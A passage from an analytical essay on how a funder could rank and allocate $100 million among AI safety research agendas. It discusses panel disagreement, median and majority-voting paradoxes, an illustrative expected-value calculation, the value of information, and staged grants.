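Those two statements are compatible because adding an item to a list doesn't put anyone's work last, as a ranking must. More than 100 people could endorse both evaluations and better security without saying which should get the next $10 million. For a funder, the Singapore documents are most useful before the ranking starts, as a check that the panel hasn't overlooked an agenda. The 2026 edition notes that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents and expresses doubt that scientific progress is the main bottleneck, so work on getting developers to adopt known methods might also belong on the list.

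### How well experts agree about proposals

Even in established sciences, experts often disagree about which proposals are best. Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) recreated the US National Institutes of Health's review process in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*. Between them, 43 experienced reviewers scored 25 real applications for cancer research. On average, two reviewers' scores for the same application were no closer than scores for two different applications.

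All 25 applications had eventually won funding, so reviewers might still agree about which proposals are hopeless. That agreement would be little help to a panel choosing among AI safety agendas, since nobody would commission a paper on an agenda that informed people thought worthless. The panel's members would also have less evidence to go on than reviewers of cancer research, who can look at decades of results.

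Averaging more opinions helps if the raters' errors are independent. Suppose 20% of the variation in individual ratings reflects real differences between the proposals, and the other 80% reflects who happened to rate them. If *n* people rate each proposal, the share of the variation in the averages that reflects real differences is:

0.2*n* ÷ (0.2*n* + 0.8)

Proposals near the top of O'Brien and colleagues' table usually have four raters, which makes the share 50%. Reaching 80% takes 16 raters, and reaching 90% takes 36. If individual ratings contain no information about the differences, as the cancer study found, adding raters will not help.

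The survey suggests that agreement varies widely between kinds of research. The 16 ratings of work on detecting hidden abilities in models had an average variance of only 0.29, so nearly all of them were within a point of each other. For building verifiable AI systems, which had 12 raters, the variance was 2.80, so many ratings were near opposite ends of the scale. Respondents also disagreed sharply about data center security and the analysis of features and circuits. In such areas, an average near 3 or 4 may match almost no respondent's opinion.

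### What a median hides

Using the median keeps one eccentric member from distorting a Copenhagen panel's ranking, but very different patterns of opinion can produce the same median. Suppose five members rank the four agendas like this.

| Agenda | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Dev | Eva | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment theory | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Weight security | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
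| Evaluations | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Interpretability | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

Alignment theory and weight security tie, even though almost all the panelists rank weight security second, while they rank alignment theory either near the top or last. A funder who saw the individual rankings would probably want to know what Ana and Ben believe about alignment theory that Dev and Eva don't.

A median can also reverse the order of two agendas when the panel adds others. Suppose two of three members prefer interpretability to alignment theory. If the members rank only those two, interpretability has a median rank of 1 and alignment theory 2. If the panel then adds evaluations and weight security and the members rank all four, alignment theory can end up with the better median rank.

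| Agenda | First member | Second member | Third member | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Alignment theory | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Evaluations | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Weight security | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Alignment theory now ranks ahead of interpretability, although no panelist has changed their mind about the two. This matters for AI safety because there is no natural list of agendas, so an organizer who split evaluations into biological and cyber evaluations could change the order of the other agendas.

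### When majorities run in a circle

Voting on the agendas two at a time avoids that problem but creates another, which the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. Suppose three members estimate the benefit per dollar of three agendas as follows.

| Member | Evaluations | Weight security | Alignment theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| Ben | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Chloe | 5 | 4 | 30 |
| Average | 5.7 | 6 | 12 |
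| Median | 5 | 6 | 5 |

Ana and Chloe prefer evaluations to weight security, Ana and Ben prefer weight security to alignment theory, and Ben and Chloe prefer alignment theory to evaluations. The majority preferences therefore form a cycle, even though each member's own ranking is consistent. Median ranks don't help, because every agenda comes first for one member, second for another and third for the last, so all three tie.

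If the panel votes on two agendas and then matches the winner against the third, the result depends on the order of the votes. Alignment theory wins if the first vote is between evaluations and weight security, but evaluations wins if the first vote is between weight security and alignment theory. Whoever sets the order could therefore choose the winner.

Arrow, one of the economists Quiggin would have invited, proved in 1951 that with three or more options, any method of combining rankings that doesn't simply follow one member can produce an inconsistent order, override a unanimous preference, or let the order of two options depend on how members rank other options.

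A panel can avoid this by combining estimated benefits instead of ranks. Averages always give a consistent order, and here they put alignment theory first. If the panel considers each member equally likely to be right, the average is also the correct expected benefit. This is an advantage when a few members see a small chance of a huge payoff that the rest dismiss, because a median would ignore their estimates.

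When a panel averages its estimates, one member can decide the result. Alignment theory comes first only because of Chloe's 30. If she had said 6, her own ranking would be the same, but alignment theory would have averaged 4 and come last. The median of the benefits is less affected by one extreme estimate, and it puts weight security first. A panel should choose its method before anyone submits estimates, and should publish the individual estimates so that readers can see how much the ranking depends on one person.

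### Discussion, outside forecasters and disclosed interests

Discussion would help most when panelists misunderstand each other. If Chloe answered 30 because she assumes developers will adopt the theory, and Ana answered 1 because she assumes they won't, the two may agree about the research and could argue about adoption instead. In the Delphi study of AI risks, experts could discuss their judgments anonymously, so nobody had to defer to a famous colleague.

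Agreement after a discussion is weak evidence that the panel is right. In a 2017 study, Pier and colleagues had four panels discuss and score the same applications. Members of the same panel agreed more after talking, but the panels agreed less with one another. Each panel had apparently settled on its own standard. A funder could learn more by giving the same papers to two panels that don't communicate and using the differences between their rankings to measure the error. Different organizers should choose the two panels, which would also meet Quiggin's objection to a like-minded group.

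Sachs recommended that future panels take more time, include several members with long experience in each field, and circulate their first assessments for comment before publishing them. Circulating the assessments would take little extra work, and an outside reader might catch mistakes like the misapplied cutoff in the survey. Finding members with long experience is harder in AI safety, where some agendas are only a few years old.

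Outside forecasters could supply some of the estimates that specialists have a reason to inflate. A panel could ask forecasters with good track records whether an interpretability method will find at least 80% of deliberately planted faults by the end of 2028, or whether three leading developers will be using it by then, and later check their answers. Forecasters could also give an independent estimate of whether adoption would prevent a catastrophe, but they haven't been shown to be good at answering that kind of question.

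O'Brien and colleagues suggest that future versions of their survey ask respondents for their fields, so that analysts can take these into account. Suppose interpretability and evaluations researchers each rate their own area 4.5, while outsiders rate interpretability 3.5 and evaluations 4.3. The two areas would tie on insiders' scores, but evaluations would be clearly ahead on outsiders' scores.

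The panel would still have to interpret the gap. Interpretability researchers may rate their field highly because they want grants, because they know more about it, or because only people who already believed in it chose to work on it. Excluding them would remove their knowledge along with their self-interest. It might be better to let them estimate how likely their methods are to work, since others can later check those estimates, and to have people who will not receive the money compare the field with other agendas.

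## A worked ranking of four agendas on $100 million

Suppose a funder has $100 million to divide among evaluations, interpretability, weight security and alignment theory, in four grants of $25 million. Ranking these agendas shows which inputs determine the order. The inputs below are illustrative, though a panel could find some evidence for each.

Each grant's score is the share of the total risk that it can be expected to remove, where the risk is that AI causes human extinction:

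Score = chance that the grant solves the problem × adoption × counterfactual share × chance of being in time × share of total risk removed

The first term comes from the log-uniform formula, with $10 billion as the highest plausible cost of solving each problem. Adoption is the chance that developers use the solution. The last term is the share of the risk that would disappear if they used it in time.

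| Agenda | Already spent | Adoption | Counterfactual share | In time | Share of total risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | $200 million | 60% | 50% | 90% | 10% |
| Interpretability | $500 million | 70% | 50% | 50% | 30% |
| Weight security | $300 million | 50% | 40% | 80% | 15% |
| Alignment theory | $50 million | 50% | 90% | 15% | 40% |

### Where the inputs could come from

Grant records are a starting point for estimating past spending, but they omit much of it. *A genealogy of AI safety* itemizes $96.7 million in grants for evaluations. Nearly all of that money dates from 2024 and 2025, and about $76 million came from public bodies in Canada, Australia, the European Union and the United States. For interpretability, it finds only $1.04 million in grants but counts 657 papers in 2025 alone. Companies and general-purpose grants must have paid for most of that work, and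 investors put $50 million into one interpretability start-up, Goodfire. The $500 million in the table is a guess at the total from all sources.

To estimate adoption and the counterfactual share, a panel could commission forecasts about individual grants. FutureSearch's *AI Safety Grant Donor Forecasts* considers a grant to Foresight, a nonprofit with research hubs in San Francisco and Berlin. The forecast starts from the fact that the hubs' 2026 researchers are already in place and will produce work with or without the grant. It also counts adoption only by unaffiliated organizations, which leaves fewer cases to credit to the grant. A panel would need a similar rule to stop authors from counting their own colleagues as adopters.

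Forecasts of AI progress could help estimate the chance of being in time. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) reports several forecasts for an "automated coder", an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human programmers. One forecaster, Brendan Halstead, put the chance of reaching it by January 2035 at 80%. If alignment theory needs about ten years, the 20% chance of not reaching it by then is close to the table's 15%.

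Three months later the same group had revised its forecast. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect 2027 to bring AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows down. Neither milestone is a catastrophe, so a panel would have to add its own estimate of the time from milestone to catastrophe. After such a revision, however, the panel could defend 5% as easily as 15%.

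The last column has the weakest evidence. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that experts expected a whole set of pragmatic safeguards to cut the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities by about 44%, and from AI pursuing its own goals by about 47%. The 40% for alignment theory alone looks high by comparison, but the experts were considering modest measures over five years, and a full solution to alignment would be a much larger achievement.

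### The first grant

A first grant to alignment theory would raise total spending on it from $50 million to $75 million. The chance that the grant solves the problem is ln(75/50) ÷ ln(10,000/50), or 7.7%. Multiplying this by the other four inputs gives 0.00207, or 20.7 per 10,000, so the grant would remove about 0.2% of the total risk.

| Agenda | Chance that $25 million solves the problem | Other four inputs multiplied | Score per 10,000 |
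|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment theory | 7.7% | 2.7% | 20.7 |
| Interpretability | 1.6% | 5.25% | 8.6 |
| Evaluations | 3.0% | 2.7% | 8.1 |
| Weight security | 2.3% | 2.4% | 5.5 |

Alignment theory's lead comes entirely from the first column. The other four inputs multiply to the same figure for theory as for evaluations, because theory's larger effect and higher counterfactual share offset its poor chance of being ready in time. Interpretability would be worth the most if solved, but the world has already spent ten times as much on it as on theory. Dickens suggests more simply that cost-effectiveness may be inversely proportional to the money already invested. That rule would favor theory over interpretability by ten to one on this input, compared with a little under five to one under the log-uniform formula.

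This result conflicts with the specialists' ratings. O'Brien and colleagues found that six of the ten areas the specialists rated most promising were about improving evaluations, and they recommend that funders with less than $10 million to spend over two years support independent tests of dangerous capabilities. The areas closest to alignment theory ranked near the middle or below. Part of the conflict arises because the survey didn't ask how much others had spent on each area or whether they would fund it anyway. But the specialists also had information that the formula lacks. The formula favors any problem on which the world has spent little, including one that researchers have avoided because they see no way to make progress.

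The formula probably misjudges weight security too. *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* describes problems that combine a task of unknown difficulty with a large, predictable cost, so no sum below that cost can solve them. Securing a data center has costs like that, so a single $25 million grant may have less than the 2.3% chance in the table, and a much larger program may do better than the formula predicts. The problem is not solved yet. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* judged that Anthropic and OpenAI were not yet secure against AI agents, though it said the model weights might be better protected than the rest.

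### The other three grants

The second, third and fourth grants to alignment theory score 14.7, 11.4 and 9.3. These scores fall partly because an earlier grant may already have solved the problem. All three are still above interpretability's 8.6, so the whole $100 million goes to alignment theory.

The total score is then 56.0 per 10,000. Giving each agenda $25 million would score 42.8, ignoring how the agendas affect one another's value. Following the ranking therefore scores about 31% higher than an even split, a useful gain but much smaller than the gap between first and last place might suggest.

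If theory's chance of being in time is 5% instead of 15%, its first grant scores only 6.9, and theory goes from receiving the entire budget to receiving nothing. Interpretability's first three grants score 8.6, 8.2 and 7.8, and the first evaluations grant scores 8.1, so interpretability gets $75 million and evaluations $25 million, for a total of 32.6. Giving everything to theory would score 18.7. Informed people's estimates of theory's chance of being in time differ by more than these two figures do.

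### The price of the benefits

To turn the scores into benefit-cost ratios, the panel needs a value for human life and a probability of extinction. At $1 million per life, about a tenth of the usual American figure, the lives of 8 billion people are worth $8 quadrillion. If the chance of extinction is 1%, the expected loss is $80 trillion. A $25 million grant to alignment theory that removes 0.207% of that loss is worth about $165 billion, a ratio of about 6,600. The ratios are about 2,700 for interpretability, 2,600 for evaluations and 1,750 for weight security.

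All four agendas would pass any test a Copenhagen panel has used. Even if the chance of extinction were one in 10,000, weight security would return more than $17 per dollar, enough to qualify for the Copenhagen Consensus Center's 2023 list. If the chance were 10%, every ratio in the ranking would be ten times as high and the order would stay the same, provided the added risk was spread over the scenarios in the same proportions.

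Ratios this large are suspicious, though they could justify spending on the field as a whole even after a large correction for noise. They don't help the funder choose among the four agendas.

### Which inputs change the allocation

The scores are products, so cutting any of theory's last four inputs by a given percentage cuts its score by the same percentage. The table shows how far each of these inputs could fall, with everything else unchanged, before theory lost some or all of the money.

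| Input for alignment theory | Value used | Theory gets all $100 million above | Theory gets nothing below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption | 50% | 46% | 19% |
| Counterfactual share | 90% | 83% | 34% |
| In time | 15% | 13.8% | 5.7% |
| Share of total risk removed | 40% | 37% | 15% |

Theory would lose its last grant if any one of its four factors fell by only 8%, so the recommendation to give it all the money shouldn't be taken very seriously. Theory would lose all its funding only if a factor fell by 62%. For the counterfactual share, a fall that large would mean that other funders would pay for about two-thirds of the work, rather than the tenth the table assumes. The chance of being in time could fall that far after one quarter of bad forecasts.

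Money already spent matters about as much. If all of Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to Resolution counts as spending on theory, theory's total rises from $50 million to $210 million, and the score for its next grant falls from 20.7 to 7.9. Interpretability then gets $50 million, and evaluations and theory get $25 million each. The effect may be smaller, because Resolution may also do research that a panel would put under another agenda. It could be larger, because a grant that size would lower theory's counterfactual share as well.

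The figure for interpretability is just as important and even less certain. If the world has spent $250 million on it instead of $500 million, interpretability and theory get $50 million each. If past spending is below about $135 million, interpretability ranks first. A panel that counted only the $1.04 million in itemized grants would rank interpretability far ahead of the other agendas, simply because companies don't publish what they spend on it. Giving by the funders in the *AI safety funder bulletin* is also growing so fast that even a careful count would soon be out of date.

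A hundredfold change in the highest plausible cost affects the ranking less than a threefold change in the chance of being in time. Raising this cost from $10 billion to $100 billion for every agenda lowers all the scores and puts evaluations slightly ahead of interpretability, but theory still gets the whole budget. Raising it to $1 trillion for theory alone leaves theory's first grant in first place with a score of 11.1, but its later grants rank below interpretability and evaluations.

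If there is only a 30% chance that $10 billion would be enough to solve alignment theory, the first grant to it scores 6.2 and the panel gives alignment theory no money. Panelists who disagree about alignment theory may well be disagreeing about this probability, so the published table of inputs should list it in a separate column.

### Paying to find out

If the chance of being in time can decide the ranking, the funder might consider paying to learn more about it. Suppose theory's chance is equally likely to be 5% or 25%, so the average is still 15%. The funder can calculate in three steps what it is worth to learn the right figure before making the first grant.

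1. Without the information, the funder gives the first $25 million to theory, for an expected score of 20.7.
2. With it, the funder gives the money to theory if the chance is 25%, for a score of 34.4, and to interpretability if the chance is 5%, for a score of 8.6. The average is 21.5.
3. The information therefore adds 0.8, or about 4%, to the expected benefit of the first grant. That is worth roughly $1 million, which is 4% of $25 million.

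The gain is small because the information changes the decision only half the time, and then it only switches the funder from a grant scoring 6.9 to one scoring 8.6. Over the whole $100 million, the funder has more to lose by staying with theory, because the same information raises the expected total from 56.0 to 63.0, about 12%, or roughly $12 million.

No study could settle the question, however, and imperfect information is worth much less. After a forecast of 5% for theory's chance, from a method that is right three-quarters of the time, the funder should revise the average from 15% to 10%. Theory's first grant would then score 13.8, still well above interpretability, so the forecast couldn't change the first decision. It might lead the funder to move the last two grants, which makes it worth between $2 million and $3 million over the whole budget.

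This is probably the realistic case. The forecasts that changed in November did so in response to METR's study of Anthropic, which depended on access to the company's internal data, and Mowshowitz found many skeptics even afterwards. A funder could hardly expect another forecast from public information to be more decisive. The funder might learn more by paying for information about past spending on interpretability, because companies already know the figure and it could reorder the list.

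### Funding in stages

The funder could also grant $25 million now and decide on the other $75 million later, assuming it will know by then whether theory's chance of being in time is 5% or 25%. The first grant goes to theory, for an expected score of 20.7. Theory also gets the rest if its chance is 25%, but if it is 5%, interpretability gets $50 million and evaluations $25 million. The expected total is 62.5, compared with 56.0 for committing everything at once and 63.0 for knowing the answer from the start. Staging the grants captures more than nine-tenths of the value of the information without paying for a study.

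Economists worked out this logic more than forty years ago, when the US government was considering a crash program to make liquid fuel from coal. In *Sequential R&D strategy for synfuels*, Weitzman, Newey and Rabin argued that the government should ask whether the technology looked good enough to investigate further, instead of the usual question of whether to launch a huge program.

Their argument starts from a two-stage project that pays off only if both stages are completed. Suppose the first stage costs $5 million, the second costs $45 million, and the expected benefit is $40 million. Committing to both at once would lose $10 million on average. But if the funder will learn from the first stage whether the benefit is closer to $70 million or $10 million, with equal odds, it can stop after bad news. Half the time it will go ahead with the second stage and gain $25 million, so the expected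 gain is $12.5 million minus the initial $5 million, or $7.5 million. The first stage is therefore worth funding without a commitment to the second.

Weitzman and colleagues considered a $10 billion program to develop fuel from coal, which the government could stop at any time. Under their main assumptions, the program was worth starting even if the fuel was expected to cost up to $11 a barrel more than imported oil. They also suspected that three or four chances to stop would be nearly as good as an unlimited number. A funder who splits the $100 million into four successive grants has three chances to stop, so would gain little by dividing the money much more finely.

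*Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects* (Roberts and Weitzman, 1981) gives the general rule behind this result. In its main case, the benefit follows a bell curve and the uncertainty about it shrinks in proportion to the remaining cost. A project with an expected benefit of zero is then worth starting if the standard deviation of the benefit is more than about 1.25 times the total cost. Greater uncertainty makes a first stage more attractive because the funder can choose to continue only if the early results are good.

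Alignment theory is very uncertain, but it may not produce the steady flow of information that this rule requires. In the log-uniform model, the funder learns very little from a failed grant. If the first $25 million doesn't solve the problem, the next $25 million has a 5.9% chance of solving it, compared with 7.7% for the first. The second grant still scores 15.9, so the funder would continue. A success would be more informative, since the funder could then move the remaining money to other agendas. With theory's chance of being in time fixed at 15%, that option adds about 6% to the expected total.

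News that could make the funder stop would come mostly from outside the project, as it did in autumn 2026. A funder who had committed the full $100 million to ten-year research in August could not have reversed that decision in November, but one who had committed only $25 million could have reconsidered the other $75 million.

Some public agencies already fund research in stages. *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018) describes how this works at DARPA, the US military's agency for high-risk research, and at ARPA-E, its counterpart for energy. Researchers report every quarter, and program managers can change a project's budget, schedule and goals or end it early. At ARPA-E, managers expanded budgets and schedules more often than they cut them. Projects with good ratings tended to get more money, and those that missed major milestones were far more likely to be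 canceled. It is hard to establish whether this produces more breakthroughs, because breakthroughs are so rare.

Azoulay and colleagues think the approach suits work with measurable goals and subgoals. One ARPA-E program, for example, required anyone proposing a new way to store electricity to project a cost of $100 per kilowatt-hour. Evaluations could have goals of this kind, and so could weight security, which might aim to keep out a hired team of attackers for three months. The approach suits basic research poorly, because nobody can say how close it is to finishing. It might even harm such research. An earlier study found that biomedical scientists who were free to change direction published more high-impact papers than similar scientists whose funding came with aims set in advance.

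A funder of alignment theory would therefore do better to tie later grants to forecasts of the deadline than to research milestones. The researchers could choose their own direction, and each year the funder would ask whether their work still had a reasonable chance of arriving in time. However, good people may turn down a job that could disappear with the next forecast, and work slows while everyone waits for a decision. In the example, staging the grants loses its advantage if it makes the later ones about 16% less effective.
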